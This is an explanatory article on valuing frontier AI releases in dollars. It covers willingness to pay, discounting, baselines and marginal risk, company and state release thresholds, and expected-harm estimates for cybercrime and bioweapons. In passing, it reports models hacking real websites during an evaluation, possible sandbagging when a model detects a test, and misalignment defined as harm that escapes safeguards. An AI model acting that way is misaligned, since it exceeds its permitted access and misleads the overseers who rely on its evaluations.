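# Valuing the harms and benefits of frontier AI in dollars for release decisions

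## What does it mean to value a model release in dollars?

Valuing an AI model's release in dollars means estimating the dollar value of what people gain and lose because of the release, then subtracting the losses from the gains. This is cost-benefit analysis, which governments have long applied to roads and pollution rules. Some economists and AI researchers want to apply it to frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a model can write software and speed up research. It may also help a criminal break into a hospital's network, and many researchers think advanced AI could contribute to disasters that kill millions.

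A developer making a release decision can deploy a model, delay it, restrict access to it or withhold it, and in 2026 the leading laboratories did all of these. In April Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), only partners that maintain important software got access, and only for cybersecurity work. In June Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The public got Fable 5, which routes risky questions about hacking or biology to a weaker model, while a small group of defenders got Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted.

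A developer can also reverse a release while the model runs on servers the developer controls, but not once people have downloaded the model's files. Days after the June launch, Anthropic took both models offline to comply with a directive from President Trump against their use by foreign nationals (Winnipeg Free Press, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026).

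Restricting a model can also do harm. When OpenAI reserved the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model for a small group of testers, it acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities, according to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. Each release option has different gains and harms, so its net value has to be calculated separately.

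### An invented release

In this invented example, a developer is about to release a new model to the public. Over one year, its users would gain $60bn more than they pay for it, and criminals would use it to do $5bn of damage. The release would also add a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. Multiplying the deaths by their probability gives an average of 1,000 deaths. At $10m a life, a round number close to those that US agencies use, that comes to $10bn.

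| | Chance of catastrophe: 1 in 10,000 | Chance of catastrophe: 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Users' gain | +$60bn | +$60bn |
| Misuse losses | −$5bn | −$5bn |
| Average deaths at $10m each | −$10bn | −$100bn |
| Net | +$45bn | −$45bn |

The release's net value changes sign when the probability of catastrophe, the least known input, rises tenfold. Without the catastrophe, the release is worth $55bn. If the catastrophe were certain, it would cost 10 million times $10m, or $100 trillion. The break-even probability is therefore $55bn divided by $100 trillion, or 5.5 in 10,000, which lies between the two columns. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its manual for appraising public projects, calls such a figure a switching value, the point at which a change in one assumption stops an option from being worth its cost. It is useful because an analyst who cannot say what the probability is may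 still be able to say whether it is above or below 5.5 in 10,000.

Full release can have a positive net value and still be worse than a restricted release. Suppose that restricting the same model to vetted firms would bring $20bn of gains and $1bn of misuse losses, and would add a tenth as much risk of catastrophe as full release. In the first column, restriction nets $18bn, much less than full release. In the second, it nets $9bn, more than either full release or withholding the model.

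### Putting a price on gains and harms

The users' $60bn comes from willingness to pay (WTP), the most a person would give up to get a benefit or avoid a harm. EPA (2024), the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis, treats WTP as the preferred measure of benefits because it reflects how people themselves trade wealth against other things they want. The counterpart of WTP is willingness to accept (WTA), the least a person would take to forgo a benefit or bear a harm.

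The economist John Hicks gave the two ideas an exact form. Compensating variation (CV) is the money that, taken away after a change, leaves a person as well off as before it. Equivalent variation (EV) is the money that, given instead of a change, leaves the person as well off as the change would. If *v* stands for how well off someone is in a given situation with a given income, then:

*v*(after, income − CV) = *v*(before, income)

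*v*(before, income + EV) = *v*(after, income)

For a benefit, such as access to a useful model, CV is what the person would pay to have it and EV is what they would demand to go without it. For a harm, CV is what the person would demand to put up with it and EV is what they would pay to avoid it.

The gap between the two measures depends on the size of the change. Suppose a model makes every dollar go 2% further for someone who earns $50,000 a year. The EV is $1,000 and the CV is about $980, so the choice between them hardly matters. If the model instead made every dollar go twice as far, the EV would be $50,000 and the CV $25,000. They differ this much because the CV is the most the person would pay to have the model, which is limited by what they have, while the EV is the sum they would demand to go without it, which has no such limit.

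Analysts seldom observe either number, but they can estimate demand and use it to calculate consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid for a good and what they did pay. If three people would pay $50, $30 and $20 a month for a model that costs $20, their surpluses are $30, $10 and $0, or $40 in total. For a whole market, consumer surplus is the area under the demand curve and above the price. EPA points out that a demand curve holds income and the prices of other goods constant. Consumer surplus equals both CV and EV when a person's demand for the good doesn't depend on income. When demand rises with income and a single price falls, consumer surplus lies between CV and EV.

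Most harms may never happen, so valuing them also requires estimating their probability. Expected harm is the probability of each harmful outcome times its size, summed over outcomes. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed framework for AI regulation, defines AI risk as expected harm over a stated period, and adds that it depends on the computing power, the data and the conditions of deployment rather than on the model alone. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) supports this point with a first, rough calibration for cyberattacks, in which public access to a model produced far more expected harm than internal use by the developer.

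An expected figure is a probability-weighted average of possible outcomes, not a forecast. In the invented release, the catastrophe causes either no deaths or 10 million, so no possible future contains the expected 1,000.

Costs and benefits also arrive at different times, and analysts discount the later ones, which means counting them for less. This is separate from correcting for inflation. The UK's standard discount rate is 3.5% a year. The *Green Book supplementary guidance* breaks this into 0.5% for impatience, 1% for the chance of a disaster that wipes out the expected returns, and 2% because people will probably be richer later and value an extra pound less. At that rate, a loss *t* years away counts at 1/1.035<sup>*t*</sup> of its size. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that US agencies are instructed to use 3% and 7%. Those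 rates come from 2003 guidance, which the White House budget office replaced in 2023 and reinstated in February 2025, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*.

The choice of discount rate matters when harms or benefits come years later. In the invented release, they all fall within one year, so no discounting applies. If the catastrophe happened ten years later, its $10bn harm would be worth about $7.1bn today at the UK rate and $5.1bn at 7%. At 7%, the break-even probability would nearly double, to about 10.8 in 10,000.

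### Winners, losers and compensation

Subtracting one person's loss from another person's gain needs a justification. The least controversial standard in economics is the Pareto improvement, a change that leaves some people better off and nobody worse off. Almost no real policy meets this standard. Releasing a model that helps millions of people but exposes a few thousand to fraud would not meet it.

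In the late 1930s Nicholas Kaldor and Hicks proposed a weaker test, which a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Feldman's encyclopedia entry *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* stresses that the payments are only a theoretical possibility, which is why economists also speak of a potential Pareto improvement. Hicks did not recommend that compensation always be paid, but he wanted economists to be more explicit about which payments or tax changes would be appropriate. Economists usually apply the test by adding up everyone's compensating variation, with gains positive and losses negative, and the change passes if the total is positive.

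In the invented release, the users could pay $5bn to the victims of misuse and $10bn to everyone on Earth for the added danger of a catastrophe. Spread evenly over about 8 billion people, that danger adds a 1-in-8-million risk of death for each person, and the $10bn comes to $1.25 each. The users would keep $45bn, which is the net figure in the table. They would have to pay for the added danger before anyone knows whether the catastrophe will occur, because nobody could compensate the dead afterwards.

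No developer proposes to actually pay everyone $1.25. Defenders of the test usually reply that governments make thousands of decisions, that people who lose from one will gain from another, and that taxes can correct any remaining imbalance. That defence seems fair for a rule about road building, but it is weaker for a harm that could happen only once, to people who never used the model.

### Compared with what?

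A release causes only the gains and losses that would not have happened without it. Analysts therefore need a baseline that describes what would happen if the developer did not release the model. The Green Book calls this "business as usual" and requires officials to keep it in the final comparison as a benchmark, even when it fails to meet the project's objectives. EPA warns that choices about the baseline can profoundly affect results.

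For AI, the choice of baseline determines whether an estimate measures absolute risk, the total danger from all sources, or marginal risk, the risk that one release adds given what other developers have released or will release. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating the total. Looking at marginal risk can also change the release decision. The Winnipeg Free Press reported that after Anthropic took Fable 5 offline, Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of the model and found no risks beyond those already posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. If Stamos is right, the shutdown deprived users of a great deal and made the world hardly any safer.

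Developers do not agree on a baseline. Williams and colleagues list several candidates: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that safety policies are inconsistent about whether to compare a new model with the world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. Comparing with the world before modern AI makes little sense for some dangers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the harm that attackers do without language models, but notes that this works differently for scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system, which have no earlier rate of harm to start from.

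Comparing a release with rival models can also mislead if a developer measures benefits and risks against different baselines. In an invented example, ten developers release near-identical models one after another. Each model adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of $10bn. Users need only one model, so they gain $60bn in total from all ten, and total misuse losses stay at $5bn. If every developer credits itself with the full $60bn, each reports a net benefit of $45bn. Together, though, the ten releases carry about a 10-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe and a net loss of $45bn. Each developer has measured its benefits against a world without such models and its risks against a world that already has them. With the same baseline for both, the first release has a net benefit of $45bn and each of the other nine has a net loss of $10bn.

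*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk climbs undetected across the industry. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) still recommends using marginal risk for dangers that AI worsens rather than creates, but warns against counting competitors' expected releases in the baseline. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. The LessWrong post *Marginal risk is BS* rejects the whole approach as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. That seems too strong, because a regulator deciding on one model needs to know what that model changes. But total risk can keep growing even if each release adds an acceptable amount, so someone has to track the total as well.

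### What the sum takes for granted

Even with a sound baseline, the +$45bn estimate assumes that the changes are small and that prices, incomes and tastes stay fixed. The changes must be small because the $10m comes from what people pay for slight cuts in their own risk of death, and because CV and EV agree closely only when the changes are small. Holding prices and incomes fixed would misvalue a release that changed wages or the prices of other goods across the economy. Holding tastes fixed assumes that living with the model would not change what people want.

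The last assumption is that a dollar counts the same for everyone. The EPA defines economic efficiency as the largest net benefit, regardless of who receives it. Econlib's *When Is a Change a Good Thing?* objects that an analyst cannot assume that $100 gained by one person exactly offsets $100 lost by another. In the invented release, the assumption means that a dollar of convenience for a well-paid programmer offsets a dollar stolen from a pensioner's savings.

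## Where do dollar figures enter release decisions today?

No major AI law or published company policy requires a developer to subtract harms from benefits in dollars before releasing a model, though several include dollar amounts. A dollar figure can define which harms a rule covers or cap the expected harm that a release may add. An analyst can also subtract harms in dollars from the benefits.

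How a rule would treat the invented release depends on whether the rule uses figures to define the harms it covers, to cap expected harm, or to net harms against benefits. The release's catastrophe would kill 10 million people, so a rule covering disasters with more than 50 victims would apply. The same rule might not cover the $5bn of misuse losses if they came from thousands of separate frauds. A cap on expected harm of, for example, $1bn a year would block the release, because its expected harm is $15bn. A rule that subtracted harms from benefits would allow it, because the result is +$45bn. Existing rules mostly use figures to define the harms they cover and seldom to cap harm. When they weigh harms against benefits, they do so only in words.

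### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. An incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

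The definition determines which risks developers have to write about. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law sets no maximum probability for a catastrophic incident and does not forbid releasing a model that might cause one.

The $1bn and 50-person thresholds are separate tests, so dividing one by the other, which gives $20m a person, does not produce a price for a life. If a life is valued at $10m, an accident with 40 deaths and $900m of property damage comes to $1.3bn but meets neither test. An accident with 51 deaths and no property damage qualifies, although it comes to only $510m. Legislators have a decent reason to accept these inconsistencies, since officials can count victims and repair bills without first agreeing on what a life is worth. The tests are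 usable as a reporting threshold, but they don't help in deciding whether a release is worth its risks.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter at first. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered harms of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn of damage, and banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing changes with the legislature. The amended act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses California's figures and drops the ban. The ban was the closest either state came to using $1bn as a limit on release, though nobody had put a number on "unreasonable".

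### Company thresholds and the European code

OpenAI sets a much higher threshold than California. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A cyberattack that destroyed $50bn of property could therefore meet California's definition of catastrophic but not OpenAI's definition of severe. OpenAI uses its definition to choose which capabilities to track. It then tests for those capabilities, such as whether a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, without having to estimate the damage in dollars.

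Google DeepMind comes closer to a cap. Several thresholds in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework depend on whether a model would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Such a threshold could limit expected harm, but Google DeepMind has not published a figure for "severe", so outsiders cannot tell whether it means something closer to California's $1bn or OpenAI's hundreds of billions. Crossing the threshold calls for safeguards and a review, but does not by itself rule out release.

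In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta committed not to release a model that would significantly help someone carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, unless it could first reduce the risk. Meta also said it would consider a model's benefits alongside its risks, but gave no way to express the two in the same units.

Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in either words or numbers. One of the code's examples is a matrix of "X-Y%" by "X-Y EUR damage", with the values left for the developer to fill in. Signatories must also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, add a safety margin, and hold back any model that doesn't meet the criteria. A developer could therefore set a cap in euros, but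 could also comply by using a scale from "moderate" to "critical".

### Anthropic's cost-benefit test

Of these developers, Anthropic has gone furthest towards netting harms against benefits. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, lists among its purposes ensuring that the benefits of Anthropic's models to the world exceed the harms. Before version 3, Anthropic promised to reduce the absolute risk of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. It now recommends that standard for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to it alone, because a careful developer that paused might leave careless ones in the lead.

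Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months in place of the old promise. Each report must include a "risk-benefit determination" explaining whether the company believes the benefits justify the risks, and if so why. This judgement partly replaces the earlier fixed limit. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that rivals' models pose anyway.

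Anthropic first applied the test in its February *Risk Report* (2026). The company concluded that its development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep it in a position to do useful things.

Anthropic rated four risks and listed several benefits, but gave no total for either. It rated both the risk of sabotage by its own models and the risk that they help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It called the risk from automated research very low, and the risk from novel weapons low but with substantial uncertainty. The benefits it listed were discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, more than 10,000 scientists who used its literature-search tools over 28 days, safety methods that have spread beyond the company, and advice to policymakers.

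This comparison omits two of the three rows in the invented release. Anthropic counted only what it contributes beyond the rest of the industry, and its list leaves out the ordinary value of its models to paying customers. Counting only the extra contribution is reasonable, but the list also omits what customers who prefer Claude gain over using the next-best model. On the harm side, the policy limits "catastrophic risk" to dangers such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, so everyday fraud and hacking losses are excluded. Economists know far more about valuing these omitted gains and losses than about weighing a small chance of disaster against benefits that mostly have no market price.

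Anthropic also named a possible harm that its ratings do not include. Its models may help rivals build powerful systems sooner, because rivals can train on the models' outputs, work out Anthropic's methods, or use its success to attract investment. Faster progress could leave less time for safety research and regulation, but it could also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Anthropic wrote that the net effect on risk was not obvious and called the issue a meaningful caveat to its conclusions. That seems an understatement, since an effect of unknown sign and size could outweigh everything else in the comparison.

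In a footnote to the February report, the company said that it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected harm and sometimes reasons informally. The estimates help it define which threats to study, and they do this better than a fixed threshold.

### The same verdict after higher risk ratings

The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, gives expected harm a larger role. Much of it concerns misalignment, meaning behaviour by a model that conflicts with what its developers intended or would accept. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company defined misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent, and split each part of it into three factors:

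risk = probability of misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unmitigated

With invented numbers, a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 trillion in harm, with one-tenth left unmitigated, would give an expected harm of $100m. Anthropic instead argued for ratings such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The blogger accepts the formula as an accounting identity but does not know how anyone would do the calculation.

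Anthropic now rated the risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. It also corrected one of its February ratings from very low to low, because its filters against biological weapons had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had used those platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse.

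By the blogger's account, Anthropic again concluded that its development passes a cost-benefit test. It may well have passed by a wide margin both times, so that a somewhat higher risk would not change the result. Without totals, outsiders cannot work out the level of risk at which it would fail. In the invented release, the net value changes sign between a 1-in-10,000 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, though someone could fairly call both "low".

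Most of the benefits that Anthropic listed in August were again matters of conduct, such as delaying Mythos Preview, refusing to allow some surveillance and weapons uses, supporting safety laws, and publishing risk information. The blogger gives the company credit for several of these but finds them "far short of what we would have hoped", and adds that Anthropic "cannot be objective" about its own test. An interested party can still be right, but outside review matters more when a verdict depends on judgement rather than on figures that others can recompute.

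So far, that review has concentrated on the risks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the case for rating the risk from automated research very low in February. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR was less critical of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the internal report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review and made no redactions.

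These reviews concern the harm side of the test. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers assess whether a report contains enough information to judge the risks, how rigorous its reasoning is, and how the company could reduce the risks further. The policy does not specifically include benefits in the review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, but according to The Next Web it had not done so for the August report.

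### Evidence that stops short of a total

The cost-benefit verdict covers the company's activities as a whole, so it is little help in judging any single release. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, was one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release. That explanation involves no comparison of benefits and harms. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it rated the risks from misalignment and from automated research as low and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. This reasoning included no dollar value for the release.

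Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives more detailed evidence of benefits. It describes security workers using Claude to find more than 33,000 serious software flaws, and the World Health Organization's Africa office producing its Ebola situation report in under an hour instead of up to a day. To value the flaws in dollars, an analyst would need to know how many of them attackers would otherwise have exploited, and at what cost. The staff time saved on the Ebola reports is easy to price, but its value is probably small beside that of any lives saved by a faster response, which nobody has counted.

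Harms have come closer to being quantified. The blogger thezvi reports that Anthropic, discussing novel biological weapons, estimated a 1–10% chance that a given threat actor makes a serious attempt, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying the top of each range gives 0.2% per actor. About ten such actors would bring the total to 1 in 50 per decade, which Anthropic treated as the high end of the estimates. Thezvi thinks even that is too low, given how often large states have tried to build such weapons.

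The only figure missing from an expected loss in dollars is the size of the harm. If such a weapon killed 10 million people and each life were valued at $10m, as in the invented release, a 1-in-50 chance per decade would mean an expected loss of about $200bn a year. Anthropic's test would count only the part of that loss that its own models add, so someone would have to estimate how much a model's help changes the odds at each step.

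## How are damages from misuse and accidents estimated?

The $5bn of misuse losses in the invented release was an assumption. Analysts estimate such a figure by multiplying the number of times a year people attempt a kind of attack, the share of attempts that succeed, and the cost of each success. They do this for a world without AI and again for a world with the model, and the difference is the harm that AI adds.

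### Attempts, successes and losses

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which the organisation SaferAI published in December 2025, turns this idea into six steps. Analysts choose a manageable set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. They split each scenario into quantities they can estimate, and estimate them first for attackers who use little or no AI. Then they pick measurable signs of a model's ability, such as its score on a hacking test, and ask experts how a given score would change each quantity. Finally, they combine the estimates into a range for yearly damage.

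For one scenario, the arithmetic is:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose criminals make 1 million attempts a year at some fraud, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $5,000. The baseline harm is $100m a year. If a model raises the number of attempts by half and the success rate to 3%, the harm becomes $225m, so the model adds $125m. Either change alone would add $50m, and the remaining $25m arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often.

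The success rate is usually a product too. Suppose an attack must get through three stages, and its chances of passing each one, once it has passed those before it, are 50%, 40% and 10%. It then succeeds 2% of the time. A model that raised the last chance to 15% would raise the success rate to 3%. When attackers have several routes, the analyst must instead calculate the chance that at least one works. For two independent routes that each work 10% of the time, that chance is 19%, so modeling only one of them would understate the risk.

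Experts have to supply many of these numbers, because little data links actual losses to AI. SaferAI asks them for a best guess and a range for each number, then draws many random combinations from the ranges to see how the total varies, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Analysts might then conclude with 90% confidence that a model scoring above a certain level will cause more than $1bn of expected damage a year. Reviewers can check such a claim more easily than a rating such as "significant". For example, if the analysts predict a tenfold rise in damage and recorded losses barely change, they need to explain the difference. SaferAI does not claim that the method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

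The same formula works for accidents, with uses of the model in place of attacks. A developer's own records sometimes give a failure rate. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, and in three incidents they hacked real websites, a rate of about 1 in 47,000. With only three incidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000. This rate also comes from one kind of test rather than ordinary use, and an analyst would still need a cost per incident.

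Accidents can also happen at many firms at once if they use the same model. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of an accident that costs $1m. The expected loss is $10m a year whether the accidents are independent or a single flaw affects every firm at the same time. But independent accidents will usually cost a total of about $4m to $16m a year, while a shared flaw will cost nothing in most years and $10bn about once in a thousand years.

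### A $500bn baseline for cybercrime

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) applies this approach to hacking and online fraud. It starts from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) that cybercrime costs the world about $500bn a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100bn to $1 trillion. They reviewed 27 earlier estimates, then combined two surveys of victims, one of British businesses and one of American individuals, with figures for spending on cybersecurity. Their total includes direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence, but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations. Victims reported only $16.6bn of losses to the FBI in 2024, so an analyst who relied on those reports would start from a figure about one-thirtieth as large.

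This calibration divides the $500bn among ten kinds of attack, from bulk phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure. In the phishing row, 80 million attempts a year succeed 10% of the time and cost $10,000 each, which makes $80bn. Public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview is assumed to add 20% more attempts, of which 12% would succeed. That adds 16 million × 12% × $10,000, or $19.2bn a year. The ten rows together add $67.9bn.

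This calculation counts only the extra attempts. It holds the success rate of the original 80 million at 10%, in effect assuming that existing criminals would not use the model. If that rate also rose to 12%, the phishing row would add $35.2bn instead.

The authors acknowledge that they chose the inputs so that the ten rows would add up to $500bn, and they call the large share of low-skill crime a modelling choice. The division into rows is therefore not evidence about where the harm falls. The $500bn baseline also includes money that firms spend on defence, but the rows count the full amount as losses from successful attacks.

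### How the form of release changes the figure

To compare forms of release, the authors multiply the harm from public access by an exposure factor:

harm under a form of release = exposure factor × harm under public access

Public access through the developer's servers has a factor of 1. Releasing the model's files has a factor of 2, because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Filtering dangerous requests lowers the factor to between 0.45 and 0.6, depending on the attacker's skill. Limiting access to vetted customers lowers it to between 0.001 for low-skill criminals, who would seldom pass the checks, and 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

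| Form of release | Added harm a year, $100bn baseline | $500bn baseline | $1tn baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files released to the public | $27.2bn | $135.8bn | $271.6bn |
| Public access | $13.6bn | $67.9bn | $135.8bn |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9bn | $39.3bn | $78.7bn |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06bn | $0.32bn | $0.63bn |
| Developer's internal use | under $0.01bn | under $0.01bn | under $0.01bn |

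The authors compare these amounts with $1bn, the figure in California's definition of catastrophic risk. They use it only as an order of magnitude, because the law refers to damage from a single incident and their totals consist mostly of many small crimes. The total for public access exceeds $1bn at every baseline, with or without filters. Safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure to bring the total below $1bn at the central baseline.

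Estimated damages under vetted access stay below $1bn throughout the table, but this depends on exposure factors that nobody has measured. If the true factors were a little over three times as high, damages under vetted access would also exceed $1bn at the central baseline. An auditor could measure some of these factors, such as how often impostors pass identity checks or how often users get around the safeguards. Those measurements would be more useful to a developer deciding whether to prefer restricted release than another estimate of global cybercrime.

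### Which inputs produce the $67.9bn

The estimate depends little on how capable the model is. Its capability data come from results that the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI published on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, while earlier models never did. The calculation uses these success rates in only two of its ten rows. The total is $55.9bn with GPT-5.5's result and $49.9bn for a model that never completes the attack, which is still about 50 times the $1bn reference. The dollar total is therefore not much use for telling a dangerous model from a fairly harmless one.

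Even the 60% success rate is in doubt. When the authors multiplied the chances of getting through each stage of a ransomware attack, taken from Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), a companion study to SaferAI's method, they got 8.4%. They leave the sevenfold difference unresolved. The lower figure would reduce the total to about $52bn.

Defensive use matters more. A model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders, but the authors set this help to zero. The total would fall to $43.1bn if this help cancelled half the added harm from the more common, lower-skill attacks, and to $18.25bn if it cancelled all of that harm. A developer adding up costs and benefits can subtract the defensive gains from the misuse losses or list them among the benefits, but doing both would count them twice.

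The formula also uses a fixed number of attempts, so it cannot represent how attackers and defenders react to each other. A profitable attack attracts more criminals, which raises the number of attempts. As losses mount, firms spend more on security, which lowers the success rate, and the easiest targets run out. Together, these responses could raise or lower the total damage.

The authors did not interview experts in the way SaferAI recommends, or run the simulation that would show how uncertainty in the inputs affects the total. They call most of the inputs illustrative and write that the values "should not be used as inputs to release decisions without independent validation". They still conclude that public access to such a model adds more than $1bn of expected harm a year. That seems reasonable if the comparison is a world without AI, because even at the lowest baseline, the other inputs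 would have to overstate the harm by a factor of more than 13 to bring it below $1bn. But a release adds much less harm if an equally capable rival model is already public.

### Why biology got no figure

The same authors tried the formula on biological weapons but declined to give a number. Analysts can compare cybercrime estimates with breach reports and victim surveys. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that no useful record exists of how many people attempt them each year, how often an attempt succeeds or how many people a successful attack would kill. Experts can still guess each quantity, but nobody can check their guesses against outcomes.

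Tests of AI models do not fill the gap. Although they measure knowledge well, they measure hands-on work badly, and some of the knowledge tests have become too easy to distinguish between models. Anthropic ran trials in which people worked on a task with and without a model. Claude Opus 4 multiplied their scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the company's preset warning level of 2. Testers then judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small, the results had no confidence intervals, and a model may perform below its ability if it detects a test. A RAND study of earlier models found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI.

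It is reassuring that information alone does not get an attacker through the physical stages, which remain hard, but the authors warn that laboratory automation is making them easier. Even if the other stages remain unlikely to succeed, a model that doubles the chance of getting through one stage doubles the chance of the whole attack. That chance may still be very small, but expected harm doubles with it.

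Righetti (2025), in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates damages conditional on a test result. The estimate assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan. Drawing on historical cases, expert judgement and comparisons with similar events, Righetti concludes that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or about $100bn in damages. These figures imply that the average epidemic kills about 1.4 million people and that the estimate values each death at a little over $8m.

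Before using this figure to decide whether to release a model, an analyst would still have to establish that the model has the stated effect on graduates, and how much of that effect people could already get elsewhere.

### From a 1% chance to hundreds of billions

Even a small probability of a pandemic produces a large expected loss. If an event the size of COVID-19 did $20 trillion of damage, a 1% annual chance of one would mean an expected loss of $200bn a year. If it did $50 trillion of damage, the expected loss would be $500bn a year. Such damage estimates differ in large part because some analysts count only lost output, while others also put a dollar value on the deaths.

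Anthropic uses COVID-19 as a yardstick for catastrophic damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which concerns damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". An event beyond that threshold would cause a larger loss than COVID-19 did, but its probability is much harder to estimate than the loss. The illustrative calculation in the table shows how quickly the uncertainty grows when an analyst multiplies several rough probabilities. It assumes ten threat actors, the same three ranges for each, and a loss of $20 trillion. The middle column uses the geometric mean of each range's endpoints, which is about 3.2% for a range of 1% to 10%.

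| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an actor makes a serious attempt | 1% | 3.2% | 10% |
| Chance that the attempt succeeds | 1% | 3.2% | 10% |
| Chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Product for one actor, per decade | 0.0005% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Expected loss a year from ten actors | $0.1bn | $2bn | $40bn |

Each of the three ranges spans at most a factor of ten, but the product of the high values is 400 times the product of the low values. Even the high product is well below $200bn a year, because the high column amounts to a yearly chance of about 0.2%.

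The 400-fold range exaggerates the uncertainty if the three errors are unrelated, since they would seldom all be extreme in the same direction. If each range covers 90% of the plausible values, and those values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then independent errors give a 90% range of about 34-fold for the product. The range moves back towards 400-fold if an expert who is too optimistic about one step is too optimistic about all of them.

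Shared errors also raise the expected loss, because the high outcomes pull the average further above the middle value. In this example, the average loss is about $3.6bn a year with independent errors and about $10.5bn with fully shared errors. Two analysts who agree on every range in the table could therefore differ threefold on the expected harm if they disagree about whether the errors are shared.

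### Harms with no record

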